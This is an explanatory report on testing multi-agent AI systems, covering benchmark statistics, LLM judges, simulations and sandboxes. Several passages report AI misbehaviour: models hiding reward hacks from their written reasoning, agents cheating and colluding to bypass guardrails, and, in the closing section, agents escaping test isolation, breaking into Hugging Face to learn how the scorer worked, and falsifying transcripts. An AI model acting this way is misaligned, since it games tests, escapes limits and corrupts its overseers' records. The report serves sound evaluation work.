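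Red teaming belongs mainly to this third step. For groups of agents, Reid and colleagues suggest giving ambiguous instructions or incompatible goals, withholding information from one agent, adding an agent that malfunctions, and making tools unavailable. They also want the red team to be independent of the developers, who have a delivery date to meet, or at least to have incentives that reward serious testing. The company uses the red team's findings to revise the first step. If the team finds that the buying agent treats a supplier's out-of-office reply as confirmation of an order, the company has to add reading suppliers' emails to its list of critical capabilities.

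### What to compare a score with

A 9% failure rate could be a disaster or an improvement, depending on the alternative. Reid and colleagues list four useful baselines for a team of agents: a single agent, people who do similar work, the best possible result where it can be calculated, and the system's own performance when it first went live. The last shows whether the system is getting worse.

An agent that does nothing is another good baseline. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten agent benchmarks. In one of them, a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, presumably because the correct result was to leave the booking alone. A score of 50% on those tasks is therefore much less impressive than it looks. The manufacturer could run a similar check by replacing its buying agent with a script that repeats last year's orders.

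### What a clean result establishes

Testers often find no failures at all, and then they need to know how high the true failure rate could still be. Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials the bound is about 1%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.3%, the figure given earlier for the agent that never tried to disable its approval step. Testers who always use this method will set the bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that any particular bound has a 95% chance of being above the true rate.

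Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, goes further and calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the system has an unacceptable failure rate pᵤ, or that it has a lower, acceptable rate pₛ. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

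Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds that the system is unacceptable by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Kaur's main example is AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable and 1 in 2,000 is acceptable, 520 results without a failure give a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who started with a 50% probability that the system was unacceptable should lower it only to 44%. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7%.

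The formula also works in reverse. To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of their original value, a tester needs approximately

n = −ln τ / [pᵤ(1 − r)]

clean trials, where r is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one. With r = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Unacceptable failure rate | Chance that such a system passes 520 trials | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean trials | Clean trials needed to cut the odds tenfold |
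|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 46,049 |

The right value of τ depends on how harmful it would be to deploy an unacceptable system, compared with delaying unnecessarily. If deployment would be 100 times as harmful and the starting odds are even, the tester should require a hundredfold reduction. That takes 915 clean trials at a failure rate of 1 in 100 and about 92,000 at 1 in 10,000. Benchmarks of ordinary size can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur suggests that companies look for other kinds of evidence about the rarest harms instead of relying on larger benchmarks.

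Kaur also argues that a benchmark run with no failures can be stronger evidence than a run with one. When 520 trials are used to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, the run with no failures is 1.4 times as strong. But both results favour the lower rate, because the expected number of failures is about five at 1% and two or three at 0.5%. A failure that testers can reproduce does show that the system can fail in that way, which matters more than the exact rate if the harm must never happen.

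### When trials are not independent

All these formulas assume that trials are independent. Benchmarks often break this assumption because their writers produce many prompts from one template. A model that handles one version of a question safely will probably handle nine other versions safely too, so the ten provide less information than ten unrelated questions.

The usual correction is to divide the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. For families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 274 independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise from 0.6% to 1.1%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clustering where it matters. A test with no failures provides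 no information about whether failures cluster, so the tester has to take ρ from other tests or assume a high value to be safe.

Sampling several responses to each prompt causes similar confusion. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts to Claude 2, an older model, produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that nobody can work out the failure rate per response from the published figures. Users would want to know that rate because they receive individual responses.

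The assumption of independence is even less accurate for groups of agents. Vaid's agents copied cheats that they had seen the system accept, so one failure made the next more likely. Suppose a company runs 50 simulations of 20 agents each and sees no cheating. If all 1,000 agents were independent, the upper bound on the rate of cheating would be 0.3%. With a correlation of 0.1 within each simulation, they provide as much information as about 345 independent agents, and the bound is 0.9%. If the agents in a simulation always behave alike, there are only 50 trials and the bound is about 6%. The safest choice is to count complete runs instead of agents, and to start each run without memories or files from the last.

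The statistics also apply only to the kind of input the testers tried. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. This is unsurprising, because most people don't ask chatbots for harmful things. A comparison with real attacks would be more informative, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

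### Why discrimination matters more than attack success

Counting trials is harder when a red team adapts to what it sees. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the messages are neither independent nor alike. To repeat the trial, someone else has to start from the beginning.

One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts if it separates safe systems from unsafe ones. Let q₁ and q₀ be the chances that it succeeds against an unacceptable system and an acceptable one, respectively. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). In Kaur's illustration, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, so a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unacceptable by a factor of nine. A benchmark designed to detect a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts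 without a failure to cut the odds by as much.

If q₁ is still 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85, because the red team can break almost any system, a failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Even five such failures together cut the odds by less than one failed campaign of the first kind. Both procedures have a 90% success rate against unacceptable systems, so a company that knows only this figure can't tell which is more useful.

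To estimate q₁, testers need a system they know is unsafe. The manufacturer could secretly remove the spending limit from a copy of its buying agent and see whether the red team notices. If the team misses the fault, its failure to find anything in the real system is poor evidence of safety. Finding the fault would be encouraging, though a real weakness may be subtler than a missing limit. The manufacturer also needs a version it has good reason to consider safe, which is harder to obtain. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build unsafe reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

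### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing models by their attack success rates, as an organisation might when choosing between them. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition.

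Chouldechova and colleagues found much the same mistake in a published comparison of two attack methods, which had success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each request and scored the one that looked most harmful. For the second, they scored one response to each request. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹²), so the difference could come largely from the number of attempts. Both ways of counting can be useful. A company whose software locks an account after three suspicious requests should care about the success rate in a few attempts, while one that expects patient attackers should care about the rate in many.

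The second condition fails if the judge that scores the responses makes different errors on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge correctly flags 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second system. Because equal accuracy doesn't make the measured success rates comparable, a company should check both kinds of error separately for each system.

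The test items can also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They considered one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that answers all ten may be behaving as its developer intended.

Even a fair comparison needs a large sample. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%.

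### How safety benchmarks treat likelihood and severity

Most safety benchmarks measure neither the likelihood nor the severity of harm well. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those justified their levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The rest used the designers' judgment or labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

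A benchmark's failure rate is not the probability of harm in use, because the benchmark's designers choose how many prompts of each kind to include. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by the share of real queries that make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of the benchmark's requests about self-harm, and such requests make up about 0.05% of real queries, so the estimated frequency of unrefused requests is about 1 in 90,000 queries. For sexual content, the refusal rate was 84.8% and the share of queries 5.93%, which gives about 1 in 110. (Yu and colleagues print roughly 1 in 800 for sexual content, which does not follow from their inputs.) The benchmark failure rates for the two categories differ by a factor of seven, and the estimated frequencies by a factor of about 800.

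This adjustment assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's. It also ignores severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could matter more than many about sex. Suppose the manufacturer's scheduling agent makes a $500 mistake on 2% of orders, while its forecasting agent causes a $5 million mistake on 0.2%. The expected loss per order is $10 from scheduling and $10,000 from forecasting, but a test that counts only failures would make scheduling look ten times worse.

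### Judges as measuring instruments

Much of what agents produce is text, and a person or a program has to judge whether each text contains a failure. Reid and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. People usually make the most trustworthy judgments, but they are slow and expensive. Fixed rules, such as a search for certain words, are cheap and consistent. An LLM judge can assess far more text than people can, but it has the usual weaknesses of language models, including a tendency to invent things and to accept confident writing too readily.

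A fixed rule can be consistently wrong. Caban gives the example of a rule that checks whether answers to a question about the capital of France contain the word "Paris". It accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

To calibrate an LLM judge, the company has people score a representative sample of texts and compares their scores with the judge's. Raw agreement can mislead when failures are rare. If 2% of replays contain a failure, a judge that always answers "no failure" agrees with people 98% of the time but never finds a failure. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, would be zero for this judge. In one study that Caban cites, two people who scored the same answers agreed with a kappa of 0.835. A single LLM judge reached 0.567 against human scores, and a simple word search reached 0.049. A panel of three models reached only 0.432, so a panel is not necessarily better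 than one good judge.

Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system may be deployed. This threshold is a convention, and the types of error matter as much as the total. Suppose a judge detects 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good results, and the true failure rate is 1%. It will report failures in about 5.9% of cases, and roughly 85% of those reports will be false alarms. Missed failures also make clean results weaker evidence of safety. If a judge detects only 80% of failures and finds none in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the true rate is about 0.37%, compared with 0.3% for a judge that detects every failure.

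The company has to recalibrate the judge after changing it. Reid and colleagues also recommend recalibrating after any meaningful change to the agents, their tasks or the connections between them. This is easy to neglect because the judge will keep producing scores even if they are no longer accurate.

A judge is least useful when it shares the errors of the system it scores. If the manufacturer's judge runs on the same model as the forecasting agent and is given the same chart, it may also read "10.5K" as "105K" and pass the forecast. Suppose the agent misreads 2% of charts. A judge that missed 10% of the misreadings would leave 0.2% of forecasts wrong and undetected, but one that repeated 80% of them would leave 1.6%. Caban recommends using judges from at least two model providers. The manufacturer could do better by giving the judge the spreadsheet behind the chart, so that it doesn't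 have to read the chart.

Caban also surveyed 55 papers about evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. The papers were not a random sample, and a few involved no rating, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole field. Caban had three LLM judges classify the same papers and quote their evidence. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper being classified.

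### How errors build up in an evaluation

Automated evaluations of agents often use language models at several stages. One model writes the tasks, another plays the customer and a third scores the result. Caban proposes that the validity of the whole evaluation is at most the product of the validity of its parts:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ measures how well the tasks represent the intended work, V₂ measures how closely simulated users match real ones, and V₃ measures how well the judge agrees with people. If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid information respectively, at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75).

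Caban describes this as a heuristic rather than a theorem. The three factors are different statistics, so it is not clear what their product measures. Errors can cancel out, as when a lenient judge offsets an unusually difficult simulated customer. They can also reinforce one another, especially if one company's models do all three jobs, and then the product would be too optimistic. Caban could not calculate the product for any of the benchmarks examined, because nobody had measured the third factor for them. Most of them also used a fixed rule for scoring, so there was no second rater with whom to measure agreement.

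The model is more useful as a reminder to check each stage separately. In one study that Caban cites, an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. Perfect agreement between judges would not have revealed this problem, because they would all have been scoring the same unrealistic conversations.

### Whether written reasoning reveals what a model does

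Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and testers read it to find out why an agent did something. Reid and colleagues warn that this reasoning may be only a plausible explanation, most visibly when an agent writes one thing and then does another. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) was an early warning of the same problem.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, unconnected with any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well through shortcuts) also affected the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became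 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the 26% increase reflects the actual number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

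Models may learn to hack without revealing it in their written reasoning, even when no training penalty is aimed at hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models, some of them trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The models trained with this penalty learned to hack while their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

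Written reasoning is still worth reading, since even at the end of Google's run the model mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks. But a lack of suspicious reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, particularly if the developer has trained the model to avoid such reasoning. In its investigations, Anthropic treats the reasoning cautiously and also examines what alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. The manufacturer could make a similar comparison by removing last year's sales figures from the buying agent's files and running it again. If the agent wrote that it checked those figures but orders exactly the same amount without them, the check probably had no effect.

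### Whether self-reports predict behaviour

Asking a model how it would behave would take even less work. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this approach on 11 models with four tasks, which measured risk-taking in a card game, giving in to social pressure, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. They compared questionnaires about broad personality traits with questionnaires about the model's intentions and attitudes towards the particular behaviour. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and prompts, and calculated whether its answers and its behaviour varied together.

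Answers to the broad questionnaire predicted almost nothing about how models behaved on the tasks. When models answered the specific questions in the same conversation as the task, the average correlation between their answers and their behavior was 0.40 for the three tasks other than implicit bias, about as strong as in studies of people. For implicit bias the correlation was −0.59, so models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes tended to give more stereotyped answers.

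Much of this consistency disappeared when the questionnaire and the task took place in separate conversations. Only two of the 11 models still had a clearly positive correlation overall. For social pressure, the correlation fell from 0.47 to about zero, probably because the models had been following their own earlier answers. For honesty, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend separate conversations for any test meant to predict behaviour in use, where an agent normally starts work without having just filled in a questionnaire.

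Giving the models personas, with descriptions of particular people to imitate, made their answers more consistent from one conversation to the next. It did not restore the link between their answers and their behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it. A manufacturer that instructs its buying agent to be cautious should therefore expect the agent to describe itself as cautious, and will have to test it with a suspiciously large order to find out whether it acts that way.

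## Simulations and isolated test environments

Organisations start testing agents where mistakes have no real consequences. For example, if an agent places a suspiciously large order, no supplier receives it. Testing begins in simulations, where real agents act in a virtual environment, and then moves to sandboxes.

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues called simulation the "workhorse of pre-deployment testing" for multi-agent systems, because an agent's behavior depends on what has already happened to it. By the twentieth round of messages, the manufacturer's buying agent has suppliers' promises and colleagues' corrections in its memory, and it may treat a request differently than it would have at the start. A simulation generates these histories as it runs, whereas someone testing with single prompts would have to guess them all in advance.

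### How to build a simulation

The environment is everything outside the agents that they can observe or change. For the manufacturer, this includes stock, cash, machine time, suppliers and customers. A program updates the environment after each action, so an order for steel reduces cash immediately and adds to stock two weeks later. The program's rules can come from experts or from a statistical model of past data. A language model can also make up what happens next, and Reid and colleagues call a model used this way a "storyteller". A storyteller can handle actions nobody planned for, such as an offer to pay a supplier early for a discount, but it might also fail to account for the supplier having run out of steel the day before.

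A simulation should use the agents the company will deploy, with the same model, prompts, memory and tools. If the company simulates with a cheaper model to save money, the deployed system may behave differently from the one it tested.

The simulation also needs the infrastructure through which agents affect one another, such as messages, databases and shared files. Vaid's agents copied cheats from a shared record, and in Ma and colleagues' discount experiment, a database field with too few options caused many of the errors. Neither failure could have appeared in a simulation where agents only exchanged messages.

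The simulation should also include safeguards such as spending limits, access controls, monitors and human approval. Human approval is probably the hardest to simulate, because a simulated manager that reads every request carefully will reject orders that a real manager with 60 requests to clear by lunchtime would approve. Running the simulation with and without each safeguard shows how much the system depends on it.

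Testers can record every action, message and change in the environment. They can also pause a run, ask an agent how much steel is in stock and compare the answer with the true figure. Asking a copy of the agent is best, because the question then doesn't affect the rest of the run.

### What to vary

Language models' output varies from run to run, so testers have to repeat a simulation many times from the same starting point to estimate a failure rate. They can then change one condition of the simulation at a time to see how it affects that rate.

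Adding agents may reveal a tipping point, as in Ma and colleagues' compensation experiment, where breaking the cap became possible only with a third agent. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning shows whether the results depend on the exact wording. Running the simulation for longer shows whether small errors die out or accumulate.

Testers can also introduce faults, as a red team would. Reid and colleagues consider this better suited to rare failures than repeating normal conditions and waiting. Suppose separate tests show that the forecasting agent misreads 1 chart in 400 by a factor of ten. The company plants such a misreading in 200 simulated runs, and the buying agent orders the wrong quantity in 160 of them. The estimated rate of wrong orders is then 0.25% × 80%, or 0.2%. The company would need about 80,000 ordinary runs to see 160 wrong orders.

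This shortcut depends on planted errors resembling natural ones. A chart confusing enough to fool the forecasting agent might also fool a buying agent that opens it to check. If the testers plant a wrong figure beside a clear chart, the buying agent may catch more errors than it would in practice.

### What a sandbox adds

In a simulation, an order might be a line of text that a program interprets. In a sandbox, the buying agent has to log in to a copy of the real purchasing software, find the supplier and fill in the form. The software might time out before it confirms the order, and the agent might then order again. A simulation would include this failure only if its developers already knew about it. The sandbox also tests the actual spending limit in the purchasing software, which may be misconfigured.

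Archived data can make a sandbox more realistic, but it only contains replies to past requests. If the buying agent asks for a discount that nobody requested last year, the archive has no reply to use. Testers then have to simulate the supplier, so a sandbox for interacting agents usually contains a simulation of whatever lies outside it.

Reid and colleagues recommend investigating any discrepancy between stages before moving on. If 1% of orders fail in simulation and 6% fail in the sandbox, the software may be causing the extra failures, or the sandbox may contain harder orders. The company could find out by running the same orders through both environments.

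### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes an open-source simulation from Microsoft in which agents buy and sell. Assistant agents represent customers, and service agents represent restaurants or building contractors. The agents can search, exchange messages, propose an order, and pay. An assistant agent doesn't know at first which business can meet its customer's needs or at what price, and a service agent doesn't know the customer's budget.

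Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or live music. A purchase counts as a success only if it includes all of them. The customer's utility is

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40. An agent that finds a suitable restaurant for $18 earns its customer $22 of utility, while one that pays $15 at a restaurant without the parking loses the whole $15.

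Bansal and colleagues ran markets of 33 customers and 99 businesses, and of 100 customers and 300 businesses, five times for each condition. They compared total utility with the best possible result and with simple rules, such as choosing the cheapest restaurant that serves the right food. Some agents started with the three best matches, while others had to use ordinary keyword search. Given the best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With keyword search, agents running on the leading commercial models did worse but still beat the cheapest-restaurant rule.

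Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market reduced total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the fall in utility is connected to this preference for first proposals, because a longer list includes more unsuitable businesses, and one of those may reply first.

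These models are now well behind the best available, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The design is still a good example of how to diagnose a failure, because comparing the two kinds of search shows whether the problem was poor searching or poor choosing.

Bansal and colleagues checked the results against theoretical optima rather than a real market, and the customers, menus and prices were all synthetic. Their all-or-nothing definition of success is also stricter than most diners' own standards, since a diner might accept a good restaurant without live music. The study is therefore a poor basis for predicting a company's own losses, but it can help the company choose a test. The manufacturer could show its buying agent the same three quotes in different orders and see whether the agent picks the first one too often.

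### Simulated societies

Emergence AI, a New York company, gave its agents much more freedom. According to a newsletter by aigovernancelead, the company ran five simulated societies in *Emergence World* in May 2026, each for 15 days. Each society had ten agents with professions, lasting memories and more than 120 tools, including one for arson, and the agents needed credits to survive. Four societies each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5 Mini), and the fifth used a mix of models.

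*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Claude's society was the safest and that Grok's committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. According to Euronews (2026), the mixed society committed 352 crimes, and the total levelled off once seven of its agents had died. The science magazine Shaastra reports that social order broke down in every society but one.

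The crime totals are hard to compare because agents stop committing crimes when they die. Grok's society had the smaller total but averaged at least 45 crimes a day while it lasted, compared with about 23 a day in the mixed society over the full 15 days.

The bigger weakness is that each society ran only once. Its ten agents influenced one another, so each model had only one independent trial of whether a society stays orderly. By the formula behind the rule of three, one orderly run is compatible with a breakdown rate of up to 95%. The differences between models may be real, but one run per model isn't enough to rule out chance.

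Emergence's researchers concluded that an agent's safety may depend on the other agents around it, an effect they called "normative drift". Tech Monitor reported that the researchers also called for stronger guardrails based on formal verification. Emergence builds agent systems for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how companies make agents safe. The results can't be checked against a real society of this kind because none exists, and an employer is unlikely to give its agents a tool for arson. It would still be useful for a manufacturer to test its agents alongside models from other developers, since its suppliers' agents may run on those models.

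*AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reported in September that Emergence had run eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats, and that agents could easily team up to get around their restrictions. Eight simulations can show that such collusion is possible, but they can't precisely measure how often it happens. Even if the runs had been identical and independent and agents had colluded in all eight, the true rate could be anywhere above about 69%, and it would apply only to the simulated threats.

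Agents can also work on a real task in a test environment, without simulated customers or citizens. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to solve 71 mathematics problems. Some agents learned to cheat despite instructions not to, and the cheating suddenly spread through the group. Other agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools to stop it. The finding doesn't depend on how realistically a simulated person behaved, because a proof is either genuine or not. It is consistent with Vaid's finding that cheating can spread, though neither study shows how often agents would cheat at ordinary office work.

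### Validating a simulation that uses language models

A language model can write a supplier's emails convincingly enough to make a simulation seem realistic, but this gives it only face validity. The simulation is still unrealistic if the simulated supplier accepts an order ten times the usual size when a real one would phone about it.

Simulated people may also be too easy for agents to understand. If the same model plays the buyer and the supplier, both will probably interpret "the usual terms" in the same way, whereas a real supplier may mean something else. An agent's success rate can also depend on which model plays the customer, as in the study that Caban cites. Testers can try several models in the role, but if all of them are more patient than real customers, similar results across the models are weak evidence of how the agent will perform with real customers.

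Reid and colleagues also point out that as a simulation becomes more complex, it can look more like a business in general but become harder to calibrate to the particular business that will use it. Suppose the manufacturer builds two simulated suppliers, one that queries any order above 50,000 units and one that accepts everything. Both reproduce last year's records perfectly because no order exceeded 15,000 units. They would respond differently to an order for 105,000, but the records cannot show which response is right, so the manufacturer would have to ask the real supplier.

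Prediction is a better check on a simulation than resemblance. The manufacturer could build its simulation from January to September's records and see whether it predicts October to December's delivery times and prices. This would test the simulated environment but not the agents, because people placed last year's orders. Records of agents at work are much scarcer. *Agents of Chaos* warns of limited evidence about which failures occur in practice when agents run continuously, deal with real people and can modify their own infrastructure. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues still list multi-agent evaluation among the methodological gaps that must be closed for their proposed controls.

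### How simplification hides failures

Simplifying a simulation makes it practical to run, but each simplification may remove the conditions that cause a failure. This is clearest in toy tasks, such as the games researchers often use to test cooperation, in which agents divide money or share a resource. An agent that shares fairly in such a game may still hoard machine time in a factory, because its apparent values can change with the setting. It may also have learned the "right" answer to a famous game from its training data.

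Giving agents only a few tools has a similar effect. A test with three tools can't show whether an agent would choose correctly among 50. Clean inputs also hide errors. The manufacturer's original problem, a misread bar chart, can't occur in a simulation that supplies demand as a number. Testing one agent at a time hides errors that several agents share, such as those of the five fraud detectors.

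Short runs miss failures that take time to develop. In Vaid's network experiment, the cheating rate in the first round of the first problem was little more than a third of the rate three rounds later. Agents may also adapt to each other. A supplier's agent could discover that the buying agent favours the first quote and start replying instantly with high prices. A simulated supplier with fixed behaviour would never do this. If an agent behaves differently when it sees signs that it is being tested, even a long and detailed simulation may be misleading.

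Removing these simplifications requires much more testing as systems grow. Four agents form 6 pairs that might interact badly, and 20 agents form 190. If testers try three wordings of each agent's prompt, four agents have 81 possible combinations (3⁴) and 20 have about 3.5 billion. At 300 runs per combination, even the four-agent system would need 24,300 runs.

Software testers often reduce the number of runs by covering every pair of settings instead of every combination. For four agents with three wordings each, nine well-chosen combinations are enough, so the company would need only 2,700 runs. However, it could miss a failure that requires three particular wordings at once. Hazard analysis can help it decide which larger combinations to add.

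### The safety factor

To compensate for a simulation's limitations, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation, p, by a safety factor, n, to estimate the failure rate in deployment. They recommend a small n for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a larger n for a complex real-world setting. Suppose the manufacturer's agents place a wrong order in 10 of 1,000 simulated runs, or 1%. With a safety factor of 5, the estimated rate in deployment is 5%.

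To use the factor, an organisation has to state how far it distrusts its simulation, which is better than assuming that n is 1 without saying so. But Reid and colleagues give no way to calculate n. Engineers can base the safety factor for a steel beam on records of how much steel and loads vary. A company could start a similar record by comparing how often its earlier systems failed in simulation and in real use. If a previous version failed in 0.5% of simulated orders and 2% of real ones, the ratio of real to simulated failure rates was 4. That is only one case, and other failure modes may have quite different ratios.

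The formula also breaks down when the simulation produces no failures, because p is then zero and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. A company that distrusts its simulation enough to choose a factor of 100 would get the same estimate as one that trusts it completely. Reid and colleagues warn elsewhere in their report against treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, but using the formula when p is zero does that.

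The solution is to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate instead of the observed rate. These are the results for 1,000 independent runs and a factor of 5, with 95% upper bounds.

| Failures | Observed rate | Observed rate × 5 | Upper bound | Upper bound × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.30% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.63% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.7% | 8.5% |

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the company should allow for a failure rate of up to 1.5%, or up to three wrong orders every two years at 100 reports a year. The bound accounts for the limited number of runs, and the factor accounts for the difference between the simulation and reality. The 95% confidence applies only to the bound, because the factor is a judgment.

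Multiplication can also give impossible results when the simulated failure rate is high. For example, a rate of 30% multiplied by a factor of 5 gives 150%. The company could multiply the odds by 5 instead, which would give a failure rate of about 68%, but it should probably fix the system before refining the estimate.

No factor can make up for a mechanism that the simulation leaves out. Suppose the simulation supplies demand as clean numbers rather than charts, and the company runs it a million times without a wrong order. The upper bound on the rate of wrong orders is then 0.0003%, or 0.0015% after multiplying by 5. But the earlier replay of archived reports, which included charts, produced wrong orders at a rate of 0.2%, over 130 times higher. More runs would make the estimate more misleading, because the bound would keep falling while the real rate stayed the same.

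A more honest estimate has two terms:

deployment failure rate ≤ n × U + m

Here U is the upper bound from the simulation, and m is the rate of failures from mechanisms the simulation does not contain. The simulation provides no information about m, so the company has to estimate it from other evidence, such as hazard analysis, sandbox tests and incidents elsewhere, and say so if it can't.

### When agents break out of a test

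Tests run in a sandbox can still harm outside systems if the sandbox fails. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring what its models could do and had not applied the same safeguards as in its public products.

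OpenAI invited outside investigators, whose findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

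The agents were trying to pass the test. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The attack was unnecessary for most of the agents, which had already obtained the data they needed to submit. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the data, but OpenAI's version did not.

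Poor test design contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. METR found that the agents looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible by mistake. OpenAI also found that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Test designers can reduce the pressure to cheat by removing broken tasks and letting agents report, without losing marks, that a task is impossible.

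The incident also undermines the test as a measurement. Once agents share discoveries, their 1,200 attempts are no longer independent trials, and the scores may reflect the group's cheating instead of each agent's skill. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it checked, though only on a small scale. Testers should therefore keep at least one record of what happened where the agents can't alter it.

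Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed agents communicating and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not realise how significant this was. Evaluations resumed after repairs, and OpenAI uncovered the agents' activity only after a security alert on July 19. The company has since restricted internet access further, created more isolated sandboxes and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning.

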